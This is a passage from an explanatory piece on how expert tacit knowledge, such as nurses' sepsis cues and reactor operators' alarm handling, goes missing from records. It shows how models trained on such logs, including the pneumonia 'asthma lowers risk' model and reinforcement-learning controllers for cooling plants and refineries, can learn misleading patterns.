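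The textbooks already listed the common signs. But they often mixed early signs with late ones, and they concentrated on the belly and said little about the rest of the baby. Most babies in intensive care show some of the early signs at some point, so the list alone is not much help. From the interviews, Militello's team wrote rules that can be summarised as follows:

- After one or two early signs in the gut, such as a growing waistline or hidden blood in the stool, suspect the disease and look for more signs.
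- If two or more of these signs occur together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, tell a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- If any late sign appears, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, call the doctor immediately.

Rules like these could have gone into MYCIN, but the list of infection signs includes the "look of the baby", which helps only a reader who already knows how a sick baby looks. The experienced nurses also judged every sign against that baby's history. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of studies that used the method, also found that nurses constantly compare a patient's current state with an earlier one. An AI system that receives only the latest readings cannot make that comparison.

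Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn good strategies for this disease. If so, newcomers fairly quickly learn what the textbooks omit, at least when they work beside experienced colleagues. But five nurses are too few to settle the question.

### Watching a reactor that is running normally

Nurses can look at and touch their patients, while reactor operators see the plant mostly through instruments, so one might expect plant records to contain nearly everything the operators use. Researchers had commonly assumed that monitoring a reactor in normal operation was a quiet job, mainly staying alert for a rare, faint signal.

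Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns examined this assumption at two Canadian nuclear plants. According to the description of a talk at the Krasnow Institute, one control room relied almost entirely on analog, hard-wired instruments and the other had slightly more computer technology. The team observed and interviewed operators during normal operation, looking especially for undocumented practices.

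*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000) reports that the operators' difficulty was picking out the readings that mattered from a background full of changes and alarms that mostly did not, rather than finding a faint signal against a quiet background. At any time, some equipment is out of service and technicians are testing other parts of the plant, and both can set off alarms. An ordinary alarm compares one reading with a fixed limit, so it sounds even when there is a harmless explanation.

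Operators dealt with this partly by using background knowledge. Someone who knows that technicians are testing a sensor expects its alarm and can ignore it, but should worry if it doesn't sound. The meaning of a reading depends on what the crew heard at shift handover, which jobs are under way and which instruments have been unreliable lately.

Operators also changed the control room to suit their work. An operator might move an alarm limit closer to the current reading to get an earlier warning, or use an alarm as a reminder while a tank was filling. Some left the door of a chart recorder open so that it stood out from the identical recorders around it, or stuck notes on the panel. Mumaw and colleagues describe these practices as ways to make important information more visible, remove meaningless changes, create information the designers had not provided and rely less on memory.

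The team later observed a third plant with more automation and computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports about 88 hours of observation there with 11 operators, or roughly one eight-hour shift each. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) also covers this phase. The operators managed their workload to keep it within their limits, and the computer displays required them to know more about the interface.

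### What the control-room logs would contain

Some of these practices would leave entries in plant records, but a reader who did not know the reasons for the practices could misinterpret the entries. The table applies to a plant whose computer logs alarms, acknowledgements and changes to alarm limits.

| What the operator does | Likely trace | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Tightens an alarm limit to watch a reading more closely | A changed limit and extra alarms | The equipment suddenly became less reliable |
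| Uses an alarm as a reminder while a tank fills | An alarm, then a closed valve | The tank was close to overflowing |
| Suppresses an alarm that keeps sounding for no good reason | No further alarms | The condition that caused the alarm has ended |
| Ignores an alarm that a test is causing | An acknowledgement and no action | This alarm never needs action |
| Postpones a routine job because the crew is busy | A late action | The delay was safe, or the operator forgot |
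| Leaves a recorder door open or a note on the panel | None | Nobody was paying special attention |

Alarms that operators ignore are probably the most dangerous log entries for imitation learning. If most of a sensor's alarms come from tests, a system trained on the operators' responses will learn to ignore the real ones too. But the reason an operator ignored an alarm, unlike a smell they noticed, can often be found elsewhere in the plant's records. A work order or test schedule may show that technicians were working on the sensor at the time, so engineers can recover part of what the operator knew by matching the alarm log with these documents. The match will fail if a test ran late or someone arranged it by telephone.

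Operators can change an alarm's limit to give themselves a temporary reminder. If the log stores only the alarms, a model will treat these reminders the same as alarms that mark a real safety limit. The model also needs the history of the limits, and ideally a note of who changed them and why.

Control software can record which screen an operator opened, which gives some evidence of what the operator was paying attention to. An analog panel keeps no record of which dial the operator looked at. If operators open the same screen before every successful correction, an engineer has good reason to ask what they look for there. The log can't show this, because the operators may be looking at only one of the many figures on the screen.

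The field studies observed normal work and did not show that these practices made the plants safer. Simulator examinations, by contrast, measure how operators respond to staged faults. Some of the practices also carry risks. If an operator suppresses a nuisance alarm and forgets to restore it, the next shift may get no warning of a real fault.

### How far to trust a reported cue

Klein and colleagues treat these interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as an accurate record, because memory can distort events. They add that people often oversimplify when they turn an experience into a list of cues. The supervising nurse named the baby's colour, skin and belly, but she may have reacted first to something she never mentioned, as people did in the shock experiment that Polanyi cited. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's best-known book, Jason Collins points out that the book's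 evidence came from interviews and observation, not experiments, and that Klein is open about this limitation.

Hindsight can also distort recall. A nurse who knows that a baby had sepsis may remember the mottled skin as more striking than it was, and forget the signs that pointed to a harmless explanation. Klein and MacGregor also warn that experts tend to choose memorable incidents. An operator who quickly prevented an accident two years ago and thought little of it is unlikely to mention it.

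Even a perfect memory of successful cases would not show how useful a cue is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the babies in a unit are infected and that 80% of the infected babies have mottled skin. If a share *f* of the uninfected babies also have mottled skin, the chance that a mottled baby is infected is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × *f*).

This is about 30% if *f* is 10%, but only about 7% if *f* is 60%. Interviews about correct hunches don't provide an estimate of *f*. Militello's team partly addressed this by also asking nurses about hunches that proved wrong and cases they had missed or mistaken for something else. These questions can expose a misleading cue, but nurses still have no reason to remember the many healthy mottled babies who worried nobody.

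Counting how often experts mention a cue doesn't solve this problem either. Militello's team sorted the nurses' accounts by how worried the nurse was at each stage. An increase in the baby's waistline came up in 45% of the assessments at the second of four levels of concern, but in only 19% at the highest. The swelling had presumably not gone away, but by then the nurses had more serious signs to talk about, so the count reflects their attention more than the baby's condition.

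Researchers can check whether they interpret the interviews consistently. In Militello's study, two people independently coded a fifth of the assessments. The study reports their agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.81 for the cues but only about 0.50 for the nurses' actions. The result for the cues is good, but it shows only that two people found the same cues in a transcript. It cannot show that the cues were present at the bedside or that they predicted disease.

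Agreement among experts has a similar limit. Researchers on one of the nursing projects, listed in Grantome's database of research grants, planned to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate the validity of a summary of expert decisions. Nurses can say whether a description matches their experience, but they may all share the same mistake, and nurses elsewhere may work differently. *Unsettling Settled Knowing* followed two neonatal units at major Canadian teaching hospitals for 24 months as they merged. The two groups first agreed to tolerate differences in their practices, but the arrangement did not last, and novice nurses had trouble learning to work in the combined unit. An engineer who interviews only one crew could mistake a local habit for a general warning sign.

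A stronger test compares warning signs with what later happened. *Sepsis Huddles in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Coggins, Carr and colleagues, 2024) compares the signs that led staff to test babies for infection with whether the babies had one, using hospital records from 2018 to 2021. This design can show which documented signs deserve more weight. But staff were already worried about every baby in the study, so it cannot show how often the same signs appear in babies whom nobody tested. It also cannot test a sign that staff noticed but did not write down.

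To test such a sign, nurses would have to record its presence or absence in different babies before they knew the results. A blood culture can then often show whether a baby was infected, even if early treatment prevented serious harm. Plants could sometimes run a similar check. An operator who stops a pump because it sounds wrong can write down the sound before a mechanic opens the pump and records the state of the bearing. If the bearing is damaged, the records include both the warning sign and the averted accident. Mechanics would also have to inspect some pumps that sounded normal to find out how many damaged bearings make no unusual noise.

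## A pneumonia model that mistook good care for low risk

Most records contain a warning sign and a later outcome, but no independent check such as a blood culture or an inspected bearing. The outcome depends partly on how people responded to the sign. Researchers in Pittsburgh ran into this problem in the mid-1990s, when they trained computer models to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

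### What the hospital records contained

The project's goal was to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of them died. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma.

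The team built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression (a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors), a neural network and a program that learned rules. They were about equally accurate. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

Every patient in the data had received hospital care. To use the models to decide who could go home, the team had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital could have tested that assumption, but the researchers considered it unethical because it would have sent some severely ill patients home.

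Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe how they made the rule learner cautious. They penalized a death among patients it labelled "low risk" many times more than a needless admission. With a ratio of 30 to 1, it labelled 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. But the penalty applied only to actual deaths, so if intensive care saved a patient, a "low risk" prediction still counted as correct, however high the ratio.

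### The asthma rule

On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, asked the project's doctors about this. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recounts their reasoning that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to a doctor sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

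This was the doctors' interpretation, and the project did not measure how much of the difference came from treatment. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma more readily than others, which would have lowered the group's death rate by including more mild cases. Either way, the low death rate resulted from doctors taking asthma seriously, so it was no reason to send these patients home.

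The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the asthma problem could be fixed, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but nobody could read the network to find out what else it had learned. It might also have learned that pregnant women were low risk because they received especially attentive care, and recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, even though its AUC on one dataset was 0.77 against the network's 0.86. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

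Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one finding changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair of findings. A doctor can look at every curve separately.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia records | Can a person read what it learned? |
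|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest | 0.846 | No |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | No |
| Curves for single findings | 0.854 | Yes |
| Curves plus ten pairs of findings | 0.858 | Yes |

The differences are small, but the team lost no accuracy on these data by using a readable model. The readable model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its curves showed that chronic lung disease and chest pain appeared protective too, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

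A doctor can repair the model by setting asthma's contribution to zero or making it positive. Deleting asthma from the data before training is less effective, because the model can then learn part of the same pattern from related findings such as wheezing. A contribution of zero treats asthma as irrelevant, so if asthma is dangerous, someone has to decide how much risk it adds, using knowledge from outside the data.

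Another curve showed how doctors' judgment can enter the data indirectly. Patients with no recorded result for a kidney function blood test had a lower risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. Similarly, if mechanics in a plant skip vibration checks on machines that seem fine, a model could learn that a missing reading means a healthy machine. That would stop being true if an agent took over the scheduling and skipped checks for other reasons.

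### Testing risk curves for jumps and reversals

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects in the same pneumonia records. After correction for the other recorded findings, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with chest pain. For a patient at the average risk of 11%, 20% lower odds would mean a risk of about 9%. The results did not depend on the type of model. The figure for chest pain is harder to interpret because the 1997 study lists that finding as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself.

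Lengerich and colleagues also developed two tests that search risk curves for signs of treatment. Without treatment, risk should usually change smoothly as a blood test result worsens. If doctors begin treatment at a round-number threshold, the recorded risk may drop suddenly there. If they follow that threshold only loosely, the risk may rise to a peak and then gradually fall.

The test for jumps compares the learned curve *f* with a copy, *g*, in which a straight line replaces the step. It calculates

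T = log P(outcomes | *f*) − log P(outcomes | *g*).

A large positive T means that a sudden step explains the patients' outcomes better than a gradual change. The test for reversals uses only the curve's direction at each point to find where a rise turns into a fall. It excludes valleys because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle with danger on both sides. The team repeated both tests on resampled data to see which features were stable.

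In the pneumonia records, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure dropped below 80. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, yet patients with levels above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney trouble, survived more often than those with somewhat lower levels.

The team then compared three datasets of intensive-care patients, collected at one hospital over about three decades. Some oddities, such as jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, faded as care improved. But in all three datasets, patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L, which is dangerously high, died less often than those at 145, the top of the healthy range. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium.

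The reversal for creatinine was stronger in the newest dataset. Risk peaked at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, where doctors used continuous dialysis much more often. So as a hospital gets better at treating its sickest patients, its data can become a less accurate measure of how dangerous their condition is without treatment.

The study did not prove that treatment caused each reversal, and sparse data can also produce false jumps. Both tests miss the effect of treatment when it lowers risk by a similar amount at every level, because the curve stays smooth and keeps rising. They would also have missed the asthma rule, because asthma is a yes-or-no finding and has no curve to check. Spotting that error takes someone who knows that asthma should raise the risk.

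Engineers could apply the same tests to equipment. Hotter bearings are not safer, so if failures become more common as a bearing heats up to 90 °C and then less common above that, operators are probably stepping in at about 90 °C.

### How averted accidents make a dangerous state look safe

A plant's records can go wrong in the same way. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an abnormal state of a compressor leads to failure 20% of the time if everyone ignores it, while an ordinary state leads to failure 5% of the time. Operators recognise the abnormal state and intervene in 95% of cases, which cuts the risk in those cases to 1%. The failure rate in the records is then

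0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1% = 1.95%.

The abnormal state now looks less than half as dangerous as the ordinary one. In 1,000 abnormal cases, the plant records about 20 failures instead of 200, because operators averted the other 180.

The distortion grows with the operators' skill. If they intervene in a share *p* of the abnormal cases, the recorded failure rate is

20% − 19% × *p*.

If the crew intervenes half the time, the rate is 10.5%, which still looks like a warning. Once *p* passes about 79%, the abnormal state looks safer than the ordinary one.

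A model trained on these records would forecast accurately as long as the operators kept intervening. *From algorithms to action* (2024), a paper on medical prediction, points out that such models assume people will keep making the same decisions. A manager could therefore use the 1.95% figure to budget for repairs, just as Caruana says an insurer could use the asthma pattern to set prices. But if an agent used that figure to decide which alarms need no response, failures in the abnormal state would rise from 1.95% to 20%.

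Checking the model against past outcomes would not reveal this error, and could make a better model look wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that when a group of patients receives effective treatment, a model that correctly estimates their untreated risk appears to overestimate it. In the compressor example, a model that correctly gave the abnormal state a 20% risk would seem to overestimate failures tenfold, and an engineer might wrongly lower its estimate.

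Imitation learning avoids this particular error because a system that copies the operators would learn to intervene in the abnormal state, as long as the recorded readings show that state.

### When logged interventions allow a correction

If the plant logs every intervention, an engineer can look separately at the cases that operators left alone. In the example, operators leave 50 of the 1,000 abnormal cases alone, and 10 of those 50 end in failure, which gives the correct risk of 20%. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions for estimating untreated risk in medicine, and the same conditions apply here.

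The log must include everything that influenced the operators' decision and also affects the risk. Suppose they left those 50 compressors alone because they could hear that the machines were running smoothly, and only two failed. The engineer would estimate the risk at 4%, and the abnormal state would again look safer than the ordinary one. More records of the same kind would not help, because the log does not record the sound. A statistical test can sometimes show that operators used an unrecorded cue, but it cannot identify the cue.

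There must also be enough comparable cases without an intervention. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana uses the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. Its records cannot show what would happen without the aspirin. A plant whose operators always follow a safety procedure has the same problem. Even if operators intervene 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, a state that occurs 20 times a year would provide only one untreated case a year. Collecting 50 cases would take 50 years, and 10 failures among them would still be consistent with a true risk from about 11% to 33%.

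Untreated cases become even rarer over a long sequence of decisions, as *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns about patients who are treated repeatedly. If operators have three chances to intervene and hold back 5% of the time at each, independently of their other choices, only one case in 8,000 runs without any intervention.

Finally, "left alone" has to mean the same thing in the records as it will when the agent is in use. An operator may log no action while standing beside a compressor, ready to stop it, but a compressor watched this way is safer than one with nobody nearby.

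*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a later study by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), used data that included people treated at home. Its neural network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, and five of those 394 died or had another serious outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, also with five serious outcomes. The network's apparent advantage is uncertain because doctors had treated 132 of its 394 patients in hospital, and nobody knows how those patients would have done at home. The study's estimated saving of about $1.5 billion a year assumes that they would have done just as well.

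The evidence is more direct for 18 patients whom doctors sent home even though the network recommended hospital care. Three of them (17%) had serious outcomes, compared with 1.8% of everyone treated at home. The sample is small, but these outcomes occurred without hospital care, so the network may have detected some dangers that doctors missed.

When untreated cases are too rare to learn from, engineers can use a separate estimate of how well the intervention works. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a way to do this for medical models, using results from sources such as clinical trials. If tests on similar compressors showed that the intervention prevents 95% of failures, an engineer who saw a 1% failure rate after interventions could calculate an untreated risk of 1% / 0.05 = 20%. The engineer would still need a log of the interventions, and the test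 result would have to hold for this plant.

Another option is to count the intervention itself as a bad outcome, which van Geloven and colleagues consider reasonable when treatment very likely prevented an imminent event. The abnormal state would then have a bad-outcome rate of 95% + 5% × 20% = 96%, so it would no longer look safe. But this rate would also include unnecessary interventions, so a crew that stops machines too readily would make harmless states look dangerous.

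Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, relied less on outcomes. They noted that experts find it hard to put a number on how ill a patient is, but can often say which of two patients is worse. Their method learns a score that matches such comparisons and does not change abruptly over time. For sepsis, they used a medical guideline to help generate the comparisons. In simulations where treatment habits changed, the score was more robust than scores trained on outcomes. Operators could compare pairs of compressor histories in the same way, and could rank the abnormal state as more dangerous even if no one had ever let a compressor in that state run to failure. But they would be judging recorded readings, so a state they recognise only by its sound would still be hard to rank.

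## Learning to run cooling plants from operators' past actions

A controller changes the settings itself, unlike a risk score, which leaves the decision to people. To do that well, it has to predict the effect of each action it could take, including actions that nobody has tried. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google, working with the building controls supplier Trane Technologies, dealt with this problem at two large sites. The sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

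### How the agent chose its settings

Both sites had a chiller plant, which cools water that circulates through the buildings to cool the air. The chillers work like large refrigerators. They move heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Someone has to decide how many chillers, pumps and towers to run and how cold to make the water. These choices interact, because making the tower water colder takes more power at the towers but reduces the power the chillers need.

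A rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations normally made these decisions, so the past actions in the logs were the program's. Any human skill in those actions came from the engineers who wrote its rules.

Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn a reward, in this case for using less energy. Every five minutes, the agent received 50 readings and chose 12 settings. It generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted what each would do to energy use and to 24 readings that had to stay within bounds. The agent rejected a combination if

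μ + σ > limit,

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a reading and σ is the spread of their predictions. If the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average with a spread of 0.6, the agent rejects the combination because 45.2 is over the limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of its decisions, it deliberately tried a promising combination that it was unsure about.

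The ten networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the spread in their predictions is a useful warning there. But the spread can't reveal a cue that was never recorded, because all ten networks had the same readings, so they could all agree closely and still be wrong.

### Logs with almost no variety

The team had less than a year of logs from the old program. The program always did the same thing in the same conditions, and many settings never changed at all. A model trained on these logs could predict energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling. But its predictions often did not change when the engineers changed the settings in its input, so it was useless for choosing settings.

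The engineers found this out by writing tests based on what cooling experts knew. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when cooling demand is about 700 kW, but less when it is about 2,800 kW. The test for this changed only the number of chillers in a logged situation and checked whether the model's prediction changed as it should. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and chose which model to deploy mainly by the combined score, accepting some loss of ordinary accuracy to improve it. Many researchers still measure only accuracy, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that they rarely connect their models' predictions to the energy actually saved.

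Even the improved model could not learn from the old logs how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team eventually trained only on data from periods when the agent was in control, although the old program had supplied about ten times as much data. They suspected that settings in the old logs were too closely correlated for a model to separate their effects. The agent's trials had broken up those correlations.

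Logs from human operators would probably contain more variety, but some of it would come from unrecorded cues. If an operator reduces the flow only when a pump sounds rough, the log will show low flow alongside failing pumps, and a model could conclude that low flow damages them. The cooling logs did not have this bias because they came from a program that read only logged sensors, but they contained little information about settings the program had not tried.

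Trying new settings was acceptable because the agent stayed within limits and a mistake would probably only have made the building too warm. Nobody would let an agent learn about gas leaks by trial and error. Even for cooling, Meta avoided training its agent on live equipment because this could cause unsafe temperatures, as *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes. Meta instead combined its historical data with simulations of conditions that had not yet occurred.

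### Limits that managers had never had to state

The chiller agent needed 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting readings. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but had great difficulty listing all the limits in advance because they had never had to think about them this way. Much of this was relational tacit knowledge, since it came out over many conversations once somebody needed it. Some limits were complicated. One temperature limit depended on a formula that combined several measurements with values that the manager had picked and that could change over time.

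The first list of limits contained mistakes. Some limits conflicted, so the agent had no permitted action and returned control to the old program. The engineers also noticed the old program taking actions that the agent's limits prohibited, and Trane then relaxed those limits. A few limits were so tight that both the agent and the old program violated them.

These mistakes all involved limits that were too strict, which made them easy to notice. A missing limit is harder to find because the agent works normally until it does something the manager would have forbidden. The comparison with the old program would not have revealed a missing limit either, because a program that never takes an action cannot show that the action is dangerous.

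The project had other safeguards besides the list. The agent could take over only after an operator flipped a switch, and either company could end its control at any time. Control also returned automatically to the old program if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. The building's control system checked each command and could modify it, much like the safety layer at Joo and Kim's South Korean plant.

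### Energy savings and a misleading thermometer

In each three-month live experiment, the agent and the old program ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The team discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept the readings within their limits about as often as the old program did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the campus as the 9% site and counts the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when equipment ran near its maximum output and the agent had fewer choices.

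The agent also learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. At Joo and Kim's plant, operators had to write a note warning newcomers about a misleading transmitter. Here the agent could learn the correction from the data because both thermometers measured nearly the same water. But the data could not show which thermometer was right. If the one in the pipe read too low, the water would be too warm even when the reading met the limit.

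### Controllers that outperform operators

Later systems have achieved larger savings and handled harder tasks. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a commercial data centre in China entirely on past data, without a simulator. The data came from conventional controllers, so its coverage was narrow. To compensate, the team built physics into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors. The agent controlled cooling units for over 2,000 hours in 2024 and improved their energy efficiency by 14 to 21% over the standard controllers without exceeding temperature limits. The data centre's operator first let it control only 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them.

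The team built human judgment into the system's reward. On the advice of engineers at the site, they penalized high temperatures in the air leaving each cooling unit and in the aisles where the servers draw in air.

The cooling agents were compared with automatic controllers, so they show little about how agents compare with people. A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, is a better test. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional automation could not control two of its valves, so operators adjusted them by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the automation company trained an agent on a simulator of the plant and refined it using the staff's knowledge. At first, operators entered the agent's proposed valve settings themselves. In early 2022, the agent controlled the valves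 directly for 35 days, and the plant now uses it routinely.

The plant's steam use fell by 40%. The staff said the agent sometimes moves the valves in ways that people "would never think of", and that they can learn from watching it. A system that only imitated these operators would not have found those movements. During the 35 days, nervous operators phoned to ask if they could switch the agent off.

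Other plants have gone further. Preferred Networks (2023) reports that an AI system developed with the oil company ENEOS had run a butadiene unit at the Kawasaki refinery since January 2023. According to ENEOS (2024), a second AI system began running the refinery's crude oil distillation unit a year later, which had required operators with years of experience. It handles 24 key operating factors and monitors 930 sensors. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* rates both systems above manual operation for economy, stability and efficiency. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reported initial cuts of 10 to 15% in steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in power, with far fewer manual interventions.

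Some gains are smaller or harder to measure. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports a saving of about 4% over a factory's existing compressed-air controller in a test on recorded data. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes an agent that ran stably in a real factory but was hard to compare with the rule-based controller because the experiments started from different conditions.

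An agent can therefore lack some of the operators' tacit knowledge and still control a plant better than they do. In routine work, simulated practice and constant monitoring of hundreds of sensors can more than make up for the missing knowledge. Steadier control may also prevent some dangerous situations. But while sensors continuously measure steam use and liquid levels, there may be no sensor to detect a faint smell beside a pump, so an agent that saves steam all year could still fail to respond to that smell. The staff at Yokkaichi said they were not worried about the agent, partly because the plant had separate safety instruments and they could always return to normal control.

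### What happens when the operator smells gas

The effect of an unrecorded cue is clearest in imitation learning, because the agent is trained only to act as the operator did. In an invented example, an operator makes 10,000 rounds past a pump, and the recorded readings *x* are identical every time. On 100 rounds there is a leak that the operator can smell, and this smell is the cue *u*. The operator stops the pump on 95 of those rounds and on 5 of the other 9,900.

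The log contains 10,000 identical sets of readings and 100 stops. As in the earlier example of the failing bearing, a learner can recover only the average over the cue:

P(stop | *x*) = 0.95 × 0.01 + (5/9,900) × 0.99 = 0.01.

An agent can act on this 1% in several ways. It can always take the most common action, keeping the pump running. It can stop at random on 1% of rounds, matching the operator's rate. Or its developers can decide that leaks are so dangerous that it should always stop.

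| Policy | Leaks caught, out of 100 | Unnecessary stops, out of 9,900 | Agreement with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 95 | 5 | |
| Commonest action | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Random, in the operator's proportions | about 1 | about 99 | about 98% |
| Always stop | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The agent that misses every leak matches the operator's actions most often overall. A developer who chose among these agents by how often they match the log would pick this one, even though it matches the operator on only 5 of the 100 rounds with a leak.

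More training data would not help, because an agent cannot tell dangerous rounds from harmless ones using these readings. However often it stops, it will stop on the same share of each. Its d′, the measure used for the miners' hazard test, is zero. If missing a leak is more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the best policy based on these readings is never to run the pump.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example from driving. A system learns when to accelerate from drone footage of cars on a motorway. Drivers react to the brake lights of the car in front, but these are not visible from above. In a simplified version of the problem, the human driver always succeeds, while a system that perfectly copies the driver's recorded behaviour succeeds half the time.

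They also show that a missing cue is harmless when the records include readings that account for every connection between the action and the outcome, apart from the effect of the action itself. A smell of gas fails this condition if the other readings do not reveal the leak, because the leak both prompts the operator to stop the pump and makes a fire more likely. If the operator had instead stopped the pump on some rounds out of habit, unrelated to any danger, the missing reason would not matter, because an agent could stop equally often at random and have just as few fires. When the condition fails, the numbers in a particular dataset can sometimes still make imitation possible, but not if the readings are the same with and without a leak.

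*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended this approach to long tasks. In the paper's test environments, methods that ignored the hidden variables learned nothing useful, while the paper's own methods sometimes did better than the expert. These methods need to find suitable readings to adjust for, so the data must include those readings.

### When an extra sensor helps

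Adding a gas detector beside the pump may not help the agent if the detector gives false alarms. If it sounded on exactly the rounds when the operator smelled gas, the agent would learn to stop the pump when it sounds and would catch all 100 leaks. But suppose it sounds on 90 of the 100 rounds with a leak and on 1% of the others, which adds 99 false alarms. The operator ignores it and relies on smell, stopping the pump on about 86 of the 189 rounds when it sounds, or 45%. The most common action during an alarm is still to keep the pump running, so an agent that takes the most common action would again miss every leak.

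With half as many false alarms, the operator would stop the pump during about 61% of alarms. The agent would then stop it every time the detector sounded, catching 90 leaks but also making about 50 unnecessary stops. Developers can get the same benefit from the noisier detector by making a missed leak count for more than an unnecessary stop. They also need rounds recorded after the detector was installed, because the old log cannot show how its signal relates to the operator's actions. Until they have enough of these rounds, a hand-written rule that stops the pump when the detector sounds is quicker and safer.

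Extra readings can also do harm. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A system that learns from images including the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. On the road, it brakes only if the light is on, and the light stays off because the system has not braked. The same system drives well if its designers cover the dashboard.

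This problem differs from a missing smell because the data contain everything the driver used, plus something misleading. A plant log could easily have both problems. If it stores readings every five minutes, the drop in flow after a pump stops may appear in the same row as the operator's command to stop it. A model could then learn to stop pumps whose flow has already dropped.

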